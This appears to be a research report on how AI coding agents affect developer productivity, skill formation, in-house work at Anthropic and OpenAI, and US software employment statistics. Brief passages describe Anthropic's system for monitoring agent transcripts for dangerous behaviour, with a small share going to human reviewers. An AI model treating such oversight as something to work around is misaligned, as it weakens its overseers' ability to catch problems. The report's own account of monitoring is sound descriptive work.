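METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February. This time, AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits it shortened them by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards both estimates as unreliable.

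The design requires developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. By late 2025 many no longer wanted to, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

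Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and seven hours on each of the other four, or 34% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up, though it adds that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing for this reason.

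Agents also made it hard to measure how long each task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising by developer instead of by task. Its later trial of Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 gave everyone AI, which avoided refusals to work without it, but the result can't be compared with the earlier percentages.

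Trials of agents are still scarce. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* says that every productivity study in its survey examined completion or chat tools. That seems too strong, since METR's first group used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that Cursor's agent had limited abilities and that developers steered it instead of leaving it to work alone.

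*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot by asking 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. As in earlier trials, one group had an agent that edited their code directly. The researchers gave the other group a chatbot limited to general snippets of up to five lines, because they expected a ban on all AI to be hard to enforce. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

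AI probably hindered experienced developers working on their own projects in early 2025 and helped them by the end of that year, though nobody has measured well by how much. The agents of late 2026 are much stronger, and these trials have not yet measured their effect on ordinary work compared with using no AI.

### What developers learn when AI helps

When agents write the code, people still have to judge and repair it, so whether engineers can move into this work depends partly on what they understand. Balepur and colleagues tested the students' understanding with 12 questions about the code they had just submitted. The agent group scored much lower. With the agent, students with weak web skills produced pages as accurate as those of stronger students but understood them less well.

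All the students then had to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because it started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning among 52 working developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

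The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01), and it was widest on debugging questions. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

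Results seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. The four participants who handed over all the coding were fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Since participants chose their own approach, those seven may have been better or more curious programmers.

The no-AI rule was hard to enforce. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

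The quiz came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what people would know after six months on the job. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes more broadly that controlled studies test narrow groups in narrow settings, and that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across a population. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the Trio trial, expects agents to have a larger effect on learning than the chat assistant did, which fits the result for the students.

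### Mid-level engineers in the trials

None of these trials reports a separate speed effect for mid-level engineers.

| Trial | Participants | How it divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers, six years' experience on average | A straight-line trend by years of experience |
| Cui and colleagues | Staff of three large companies | Less and more experienced |
| Becker and colleagues | Open-source developers, typically over ten years' experience | Familiarity with the task, practice with AI tools |
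| METR, second trial | Open-source developers, median ten years' experience | Returning and new participants |
| Balepur and colleagues | Students | Score on a web-skills quiz |
| Shen and Tamkin | Freelance and professional developers | 1–3, 4–6 and 7+ years of coding |

A straight-line trend can show that gains shrink as experience grows, but not that people with mid-level experience do worse than both juniors and seniors. Google's trial of its internal tools, which cut task time by about 21%, has the same limitation, because *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) lists a test of whether the effect changes with seniority as a single trend.

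Shen and Tamkin's middle experience band, with 19 people split between the two conditions, is the closest to a mid-level group. The quiz gap appeared in all the bands. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

*Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024), which covers a Copilot pilot in Singapore's government, did report mid-level engineers separately. Coding time fell by 33% for juniors, 24% for mid-level developers and 22% on average. The paper attributes the larger drop for juniors to their more repetitive work, such as writing unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The pilot was not a randomised trial, so the numbers are suggestive at best, but they place mid-level developers between the other groups.

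Gowda's *Software Engineer AI Skills*, published by the training company Interview Kickstart, claims that METR's 2025 study found mid-career engineers more likely to be slowed down than sped up, while junior and senior engineers benefited more. The page also recommends the company's course on AI agents.

Becker and colleagues did not find this. Their trial had no junior group and no comparison by career stage, and most participants had more than a decade of experience, which would make many of them senior. The claim is based on their finding that the slowdown was larger on tasks a developer knew well. That finding compares tasks, often done by the same person, and a senior engineer can know a piece of code as well as a mid-level one. The researchers also did not measure the large speed-up in unfamiliar codebases that Gowda attributes to them. They wrote only that their results were consistent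 with one, and they warned against relying on any single subgroup.

Gowda also argues that firms judge mid-level engineers on delivery and leave them little time to experiment. This is plausible, but METR's trial provides no evidence for or against it.

### Faster juniors and fewer junior jobs

Trials measure how long developers take to do a given task. METR's first trial left out reviewing colleagues' changes and discussing designs, which developers still do when agents write the code. In the second trial, some developers said they now chose different kinds of work to suit the agents, so comparing times on the same task misses part of how their work has changed.

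Effects on hiring are even harder to measure in these experiments. A company that gives Copilot to half its engineers for a few months doesn't dismiss the other half or redefine everyone's job during the trial. To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomise whole firms and follow them for years, and even then they would miss what happens when every competitor has the same tools and prices fall.

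Larger gains for juniors don't imply more jobs for them. When the amount of work is fixed, the group that speeds up the most loses the largest share of its jobs. Suppose a firm has 60 small bug fixes to make each month and each takes a junior eight hours. That is 480 hours, or three juniors working 160 hours each. If AI halves the time, the firm needs only one and a half juniors, unless it wants twice as many fixes. If AI saves senior engineers only 10% of their time, a firm with three of them still needs 2.7.

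Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, argue that advertised junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release because AI was best at the tasks firms usually give juniors.

The trials compare juniors who use AI with juniors who don't, but once agents are available, a firm compares a junior who uses AI with a senior engineer who uses an agent. If explaining a bug fix and checking the result takes a senior engineer an hour whether a junior or an agent does the fix, giving it to an agent saves all four hours that the junior would still need with AI.

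If AI brings a junior's output close to a senior's at a much lower salary, a firm might still hire more juniors and fewer seniors. Peng and colleagues hoped that Copilot would help people move into software careers. But juniors would need to be able to vouch for the code they submit, and in Balepur's trial, the students who matched their stronger classmates on accuracy understood their code least. Westby and colleagues expect the fall in demand for juniors to dominate at first, but allow that cheaper software may later expand output enough to open new ways into the profession.

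## How developers' work changes on the job

The controlled trials timed developers on tasks chosen in advance, so researchers use tool logs, records of code changes and staff surveys to study how developers spend an ordinary week once AI writes much of the code. The most detailed data come from the companies that build the agents.

### A developer's week before agents

Meyer, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *Today Was a Good Day*, asked nearly 6,000 developers at Microsoft how they had spent a workday. Coding and meetings each took about 15% of the day, fixing bugs 14%, email about 10%, testing 8%, reviewing colleagues' code 5% and working on specifications 4%. Coding, bug fixing and testing together took 37%, close to the 40% assumed earlier for the team of 100.

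The first AI tools shifted developers' work towards coding. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues studied open-source developers between 2022 and 2024, when GitHub gave Copilot free to maintainers of leading projects. They compared developers who ranked just high enough to qualify with those who just missed. Access to Copilot raised coding by about 12% and cut project management, such as sorting through problems users report, by about 25%.

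That fits a tool that suggests the next few lines, because each hour of coding became more productive but still needed a person at the keyboard. An agent doesn't need one, so developers' time should now shift towards the work around the code. GitHub's activity records would be a poor way to detect this shift, because when an agent writes a change and a developer submits it, the record can look like more coding by the developer.

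### Delegation inside Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

On average, respondents reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing much more. But some people spent a lot longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others chose to spend longer, for example to test more thoroughly. Anthropic could not tell what people did with the time they saved.

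More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and throwaway code that didn't need to be good. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. They also did some small jobs themselves because explaining them took too long. One engineer rarely used Claude for tasks that would take under ten minutes, and another found it quicker to make a change than to explain how the team's code worked.

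Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use that went on building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for design and planning rose from 1% to 10%. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per session, while the number of messages people sent fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Because Anthropic sampled a proportion of sessions in each period, these figures show how the mix of work changed but not whether the total amount did.

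The self-reported figures are weaker evidence than the logs. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, which gives employees a reason to rate the company's product favorably. Respondents also had to recall their AI use twelve months earlier and pick a band 20 percentage points wide. About half of them volunteered through internal chat channels, and only 31% of those whom Anthropic contacted directly replied. Developers in Becker and colleagues' trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason for caution about the 50%.

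By mid-2026 much more of the work had moved to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the newest model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

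An outside estimate from METR is lower still, although it measures something different. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Progress also depends on computing power and good ideas, so eight times the code is unlikely to bring eight times the progress.

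Anthropic has since tried to measure delegation task by task. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, so this work still took some human time. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it ran fully autonomously.

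### Delegation inside OpenAI

OpenAI found that until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. In October the average was 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. However, agent hours measure activity, so five agents trying the same fix in different ways count as five even if the researcher discards four of the results.

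At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. That use kept growing, but by August they were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of the agents' output, which OpenAI measured in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Token counts are a poor guide to importance because a decision about what to build can fit in one sentence.

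In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that these task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. The rise can't be credited entirely to better models, because the mix of tasks also changed and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. The success rates of 79% on monitoring runs and 25% on code that serves models to users also cover only work that someone chose to delegate.

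At a 46% success rate, a researcher who gives agents ten three-hour tasks has to step in on about five of them, without knowing in advance which five, so even the tasks that go well take time to check. Agents usually succeed at monitoring, so a person may need to look only when something goes wrong, but they usually fail at code that serves models, and engineers still have to know how to do that work themselves.

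Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Because the trade was hypothetical, the result shows how highly staff rate the agents but is little evidence of whether OpenAI would cut 40% of a team.

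*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found more modest changes in the logs of Codex users outside the AI companies. More than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Since the start of 2026, the share who submit at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours has risen nearly tenfold. OpenAI also reports that by May about 81% of users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than half an hour, though one such request is little evidence of how someone works the rest of the week. Most of the research team worked for OpenAI, including two of the academics, who were paid contractors.

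### Tasks that shrink, grow and appear

| Task | Human time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Shrinks | In a 2026 quotation, one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months |
| Answering colleagues' questions | Shrinks | Researchers post fewer requests in OpenAI's main technical support channel |
| Watching training runs | Probably shrinks | OpenAI's researchers delegate much more of it than in January, and agents usually succeed |
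| Writing tests | Probably shrinks | In Bhati's comparison, agents generate the tests |
| Deciding what to build | Probably grows | Agents take over more of the method, but nobody has published hours |
| Reviewing and correcting code | Grows | One engineer surveyed by Anthropic put the shift at more than 70% of the job |
| Directing several agents at once | New | More than 10% of Codex users do it with three or more agents each week |
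| Checking agents for dangerous behaviour | New | People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week |
| Work that nobody would have done | New | 27% of Claude-assisted work at Anthropic in 2025 |

Coding automation can reduce how often developers ask their colleagues questions. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Seniors also taught juniors through those conversations, so having fewer of them may matter more to a junior's career than the time saved.

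Checking agents' behaviour hardly existed as a job a few years ago, and so far it doesn't employ many people. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. Other people presumably build and tune the system. Still, new tasks don't always create many jobs, which matters for any theory that expects them to replace lost work.

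The last row of the table is relevant to the elasticity of demand. If Claude assisted 59% of the work and 27% of that would not otherwise have happened, about 16% of all the work was new. The new work included data dashboards, small tools and repairs to badly structured code that had long annoyed people. By 2026 the projects were larger. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

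This is elastic demand inside a firm. But work that people do only when it is almost free is probably worth less to the firm than the work they were already doing. A company short of money could drop the new work without losing customers. The 16% also rests on employees' guesses about what they would have done without Claude.

Agents have begun to do some of the work of directing agents, though it looks like the safest of these tasks for people. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models to propose the next step. A separate Claude judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models'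 suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team of ten has 300 hours a week for changing its software. Each change takes five hours to write, and a colleague spends an hour reviewing it. The team completes 50 changes a week and spends 50 hours on review.

Now agents reduce the writing to half an hour of giving instructions. Each change takes an hour and a half of human time, including an hour of review, so the team completes 200 changes and spends 200 hours, two thirds of its week, reviewing them. If a change takes twice as long to review because nobody on the team wrote it, the team completes only 120 and review takes 240 hours. Even an agent that needed no instructions would raise the total only to 150. To complete more than that, the team would need faster review or more reviewers.

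In 2026, as Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Bhati makes the general point that when an agent can produce ten plausible changes an hour, the scarce resource is the attention of the person who has to judge them. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report that shows the same pattern in research software. OpenAI and academic partners used agents to repair and speed up ageing scientific programs, and much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

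Anthropic responded by automating part of the review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it joins the main code. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past good engineers and caused incidents on its website.

A firm in this position could employ more people who review well, accept less checking on low-risk changes, or rely on automatic reviewers. Only the first clearly adds jobs, and those jobs are for people who can find faults in code they didn't write. One security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see the problem. Some engineers in Anthropic's interviews occasionally solved problems without Claude to keep that judgement sharp.

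### Engineers and product managers in each other's work

Agents make it easier for people to work outside their speciality. A backend engineer at Anthropic built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the company's designers. Another employee said that a cycle of building, scheduling meetings and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could become a working session of a couple of hours, with live feedback from colleagues. Staff in non-technical jobs also used Claude Code, and about half of their use was for debugging.

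Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use grew fastest outside its original audience of software developers. In a broader analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users' success depended on how well they understood the problem, whether or not they had trained as programmers. Experts in a field did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge of it.

This finding complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that software work will stay with people who have software skills. A product manager who knows why customers abandon a payment form may be able to get a working prototype from an agent. But finishing a session with an agent is easier than running the resulting software for three years. The product manager may not notice that the prototype stores card numbers where it shouldn't, and an engineer would still be responsible for the software if the company released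 it to customers.

LinkedIn has reorganised jobs around this overlap. In December 2025 Tomer Cohen, then its chief product officer, described on *Lenny's Podcast* a "full-stack builder" scheme in which one person can take an idea from research through design and code to launch, whatever their job title. LinkedIn also replaced its training programme for new product managers with one for "associate product builders", who learn coding, design and product management together. This is an executive's account of a scheme in its early stages, so it is better evidence of what LinkedIn wants than of how its staff now work.

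For product managers and engineers already at LinkedIn, the scheme is task recomposition, provided they can learn the other half of the job. But a graduate with a good feel for customers and no interest in code, who could have got in through the old programme, has a weaker claim on a place in the new one. The effect on headcount is uncertain. An engineer, a designer and a product manager who used to build one feature together could each build their own, or the company could decide that one builder is enough.

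Engineers are also beginning to take on decisions that product managers or senior colleagues used to make. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code describes people as usually deciding what to build and the agent as deciding how. In *When AI builds itself*, the company describes its own career ladder. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff work out how to reach a goal they are given, and the most senior staff choose which problems to work on. Claude can now often work out how to reach a loosely stated goal, which is work for staff in the middle of that ladder.

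Mid-level engineers can move up to choosing problems only if there is enough of that work. A team that once needed one person to set priorities for eight engineers may not need nine people doing so. But Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become harder. Its survey asked respondents how many years they had worked in software engineering, but the company published no breakdown by experience, which could have shown whether mid-level engineers were making this move.

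### Colleagues who are no longer there

In-house records cover people who still work at the firm, so job losses can look like a change in tasks. On a team of 20 engineers, for example, ten might spend 10 hours a week on review while the other ten, who mostly write code, spend 4, for an average of 7 hours. If the firm then dismisses five of those who mostly write code, the average for the remaining 15 rises to 8 hours. Surveys before and after the dismissals would show developers doing more review, although nobody who stayed had changed how they spent the week.

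Tool logs have a similar limitation, because a developer who loses a job and one who switches to a rival's agent can both appear as an inactive account. Anthropic's 2025 study avoids part of the problem by using people's accounts of their own past year to compare each person with their earlier self. But it could include only those who were still there to answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also unusual employers. Their staff get the newest models before anyone else, know how to use them and work on projects where more experiments are nearly always welcome. A bank that wants its accounts system to keep working has less use for an eight-fold rise in code. The in-house studies may show how the bank's developers will work in a few years, but they reveal little about how many developers it will want.

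## Official statistics on software occupations

Government surveys give the best national count of software jobs because they cover banks and hospitals as well as AI companies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), American employers had 2.15 million software and web workers in May 2025. About 1.69 million were software developers, 187,000 were testers, 184,000 built or designed websites, and 92,000 were computer programmers. According to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026), no agency counts the jobs lost to AI, so researchers have to infer any effect from totals like these.

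The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment by occupation by surveying about 1.1 million workplaces in six batches over three years. For the May 2025 estimate, the oldest batch dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. BLS updates each workplace's total staff but estimates the mix of occupations from all six batches, so if firms have been replacing developers with other kinds of staff, the survey will show the change late.

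### Programmers and developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes software developers from programmers by assigning design to developers. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* states that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility.

The line between programmers and developers is blurry in practice. The *Computer Programmers* page of O*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's database of occupations, lists "Java Developer" among programmers' job titles. Crane and Soto examined how people described their work in a 2018 Census Bureau survey. One person in the developer category gave their job as "computer programmer", and another described writing requirements documents that told programmers what to program.

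The number of programmers therefore depends heavily on who answers the question.

| Count | Who answers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| BLS employer survey, May 2025 | Employers | 92,000 |
| BLS projections, base year 2025 | Mostly employers, with the self-employed added | 111,000 |
| American Community Survey, 2024 | Households | 298,000 |
| Current Population Survey, 2025, full-time employees only | Households | 352,000 |

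Households report three to four times as many programmers as employers do, most likely because employers list many self-described programmers as developers. Self-employment can't explain the gap, because only about 6% of programmers work for themselves, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, and the largest figure in the table excludes the self-employed.

### How much of the fall is retitling

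The longest series come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. *Employed full time*, a set of tables in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, gives the number of full-time employees in each occupation. The developer series stops in 2019 because the survey then adopted a new classification of occupations.

| Year | Programmers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 |
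| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 |
| 2004 | 516,000 | 757,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 |
| 2022 | 422,000 | – |
| 2024 | 325,000 | – |
| 2025 | 352,000 | – |

Programmers and developers were almost equal in number in 2000, but by 2019 there were four developers for every programmer. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of programmers fell by 197,000, or 29%, while the number of developers hardly changed. Retitling programmers as developers probably had little to do with this early decline, since it should have increased the number of developers.

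Between 2004 and 2019, the number of programmers fell by 91,000 and the number of developers rose by 957,000. Retitling could therefore account for the entire fall in programmers but only about a tenth of the rise in developers, which must have come mainly from new jobs. Some programmers also became developers through promotion, a normal career step that involves more than a new title. In May 2025, the median developer earned $135,980 and the median programmer $100,390, so the two categories are not just different names for the same job.

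The recent numbers are harder to interpret. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that programmer employment had dropped to its lowest level since 1980. The household count then rose by 8% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the employer count fell from 109,870 in May 2024 (a BLS figure reposted in Salary by Occupation's *Computer and mathematical occupations*) to 92,230 a year later.

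The employer survey also shows that the number of testers fell by about 13,000 and the number of web developers by about 9,000 over that year. Even if all 17,640 lost programmers had become developers, the number of developers would have grown by only 1%, too little to notice. Programmers now make up about 4% of the software and web group, so headlines about their collapse cover only a small part of the field.

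### The ten-year projections

Every year BLS projects employment ten years ahead. The latest round, from August 2026, includes the self-employed.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |
| Testers | 187,600 | 198,200 | +5.7% |
| Web developers | 87,400 | 90,600 | +3.8% |
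| Web and digital interface designers | 132,700 | 140,800 | +6.0% |

In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total US employment will grow by 3.5% over the same decade, so it still expects developer jobs to grow about three times as fast as jobs in general. But its growth projection for developers has fallen from the 17.9% it published two rounds earlier, for 2023 to 2033.

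Past projections have missed in both directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers and software quality assurance analysts and testers, projected employment levels* shows that the 2019 round projected 1.79 million developers and testers in 2029, a level already passed by 2025. A year later the bureau raised the projection to 2.26 million by 2030. Its newest projection is lower, at 2.09 million by 2035.

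In its 2024 round, BLS projected that programmer employment would fall from 121,200 to 113,900 by 2034. The 2025 count is 110,800, so employment fell below the 2034 projection within a year. Some of that drop may be survey noise, but the decline is clearly not slower than BLS expected.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) growth forecast for developers is weak evidence that AI won't displace them, because it largely assumes that AI won't do so unusually fast. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS assumes productivity and technology will advance in line with past experience, and adjusts for new technology only where there is convincing evidence. BLS calls the uncertainty about AI very high. A high place in its new ranking of occupations by AI exposure doesn't always mean a projected fall in jobs. TechInformed reports that web developers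 are in the most exposed group, yet BLS projects slightly more of them in 2035.

### Crane and Soto's count of coders

Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto get around the problem of job titles by pooling occupations in which programming is important. O*NET rates the importance of programming to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and Crane and Soto call an occupation "coding-intensive" if it scores at least 2.76. Ten occupations meet this threshold, and they employ 3.7% of American workers, or about 5.7 million people.

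That group is much wider than software developers. It also includes network and database administrators, computer scientists, people who program machine tools, and physicists. Programmers and developers make up about 45% of it. O*NET has no programming score for developers. When Crane and Soto estimated one from the official list of developers' tasks, it came out at 2.28, below their own cut-off, because the list hardly mentions code. They were surely right to set the score to 4 by hand, based on what developers wrote about their jobs in the census survey.

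Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before November 2022 and by an average of about 1% a year from then until January 2026, when the data end. In industries where coders are more than a tenth of the staff, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

Coding jobs may have declined because the industries that employ coders had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, Crane and Soto compare coders with other workers in the same industries. Suppose that 60 of every 100 coders work in IT services and 40 in banks. If the number of other staff falls by 5% in IT services and grows by 5% in banks, coders who followed their industries would go from 100 to 99. If there are actually 96, the shortfall of three reflects something that affected coders but not their colleagues.

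Doing this for every industry and month gives a predicted number of coders. Crane and Soto then estimate

ln(actual) − ln(predicted) = α + β₁·A + β₂·t + β₃·A·t

where t is time and A is 1 from November 2022 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient β₃ is the change in coders' yearly growth, relative to their colleagues, after ChatGPT arrived. It comes out at −3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4.5 to −2.0. Over three years, a slowdown of that size adds up to about 500,000 coder jobs that would otherwise have existed.

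Two checks support the method. When Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI, most versions showed no clear change. They also applied it to older cases where the cause is known. The method correctly attributes the long fall in the number of sewing machine operators mainly to the decline of the US textile industry. It also finds a large loss specific to bank tellers, even though their numbers were flat from about 1980, because banks were growing while cash machines took over much of the tellers' work.

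### How much the definition of a coder matters

The result is less solid when Crane and Soto change who counts as a coder.

| Group | Change in growth after November 2022 (points a year) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | −3.2 | Yes |
| About a quarter smaller | −2.8 | Yes |
| About half the size | −1.2 | Borderline |
| About a quarter larger | −1.9 | No |
| About twice the size | −1.8 | Borderline |
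| Main definition without software developers | −4.2 | Yes |

Crane and Soto expected some of this, since they had chosen the group to be large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect. In the table, the half-sized group, which by their ranking is mostly programmers and developers, has the smallest slowdown. Leaving developers out of the main group makes the slowdown bigger. Developers are about 37% of the main group, so the estimates with and without them imply that developers' own growth slowed by something like 1.5 points a year. This is rough, because the industry comparison also shifts when the group does. Still, the widely quoted 3 points probably overstates the slowdown for software developers, and much of the measured slowdown seems to have been in neighbouring occupations.

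Crane and Soto also warn against reading the 500,000 as jobs that AI destroyed. Many of the missing coders would have found work in other occupations, perhaps good work. Some of those occupations may now involve more coding than before, so someone with coding skills might become a manager who builds tools with an agent and drop out of the coder count without being worse off. Information systems managers fell just below the cut-off, with a score of 2.75.

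FRED shows that the number of full-time computer and information systems managers fell from 781,000 in 2023 to 636,000 in 2025, so there is little sign of a rush of coders into that job. Coders could have moved into many other kinds of work, but employment totals don't track moves between occupations.

The estimates also leave out any extra jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive. Slower hiring doesn't prove that AI has made coders more productive, because a firm that expects AI agents to do the work next year may stop recruiting now. The trend in average coder pay did not change in 2022, although a shift towards older, better-paid staff could be hiding a change.

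### Other explanations for the slowdown

The industry comparison removes anything that affected coders and their colleagues equally, so a rival cause can explain the remaining 3 points only if it hit coders harder.

The timing of the gap between actual and predicted coder employment doesn't settle whether AI caused it. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which fits an AI explanation, since firms would have needed time to see what the tools could do. But a formal statistical test dates the break in the trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test result mixes the effects of the pandemic's end with those of AI's arrival. Interest rates had also risen and a new tax rule had taken effect shortly before June 2022.

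Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which put pressure on companies that had expanded when money was cheap. The industry comparison accounts for this if struggling firms cut every department by the same share, but not if they cut developers first. That is plausible because developers often work on products that will bring in money years later, while support staff serve current customers. National totals can't separate this effect from that of AI. Researchers have used payroll records to test it more directly for young workers.

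Over-hiring during the pandemic is a better-supported explanation, at least for the industry. Employment in coder-heavy industries grew 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year from early 2020 to October 2022, then fell 1% a year. Growth at software publishers fell from more than 10% a year to almost none. Averaged over the period since 2020, coder-heavy industries grew about as much as their earlier record would predict, which looks like a return to trend after over-hiring. This explains much of why software companies stopped growing, but it explains why coders fell behind their colleagues only if firms had over-hired coders in particular, and Crane and Soto don't have data on that.

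The tax explanation starts with a 2017 law that changed how companies deduct research spending, starting in 2022. Until then, a company could deduct the full cost of research, which usually included developers' salaries, in the year it spent the money. Afterwards it had to spread the deduction over five years. Suppose a start-up has $1 million in sales and spends $1 million on developers. If it spread the cost evenly, it could deduct only $200,000 in the first year and would owe tax on the other $800,000 despite making no profit.

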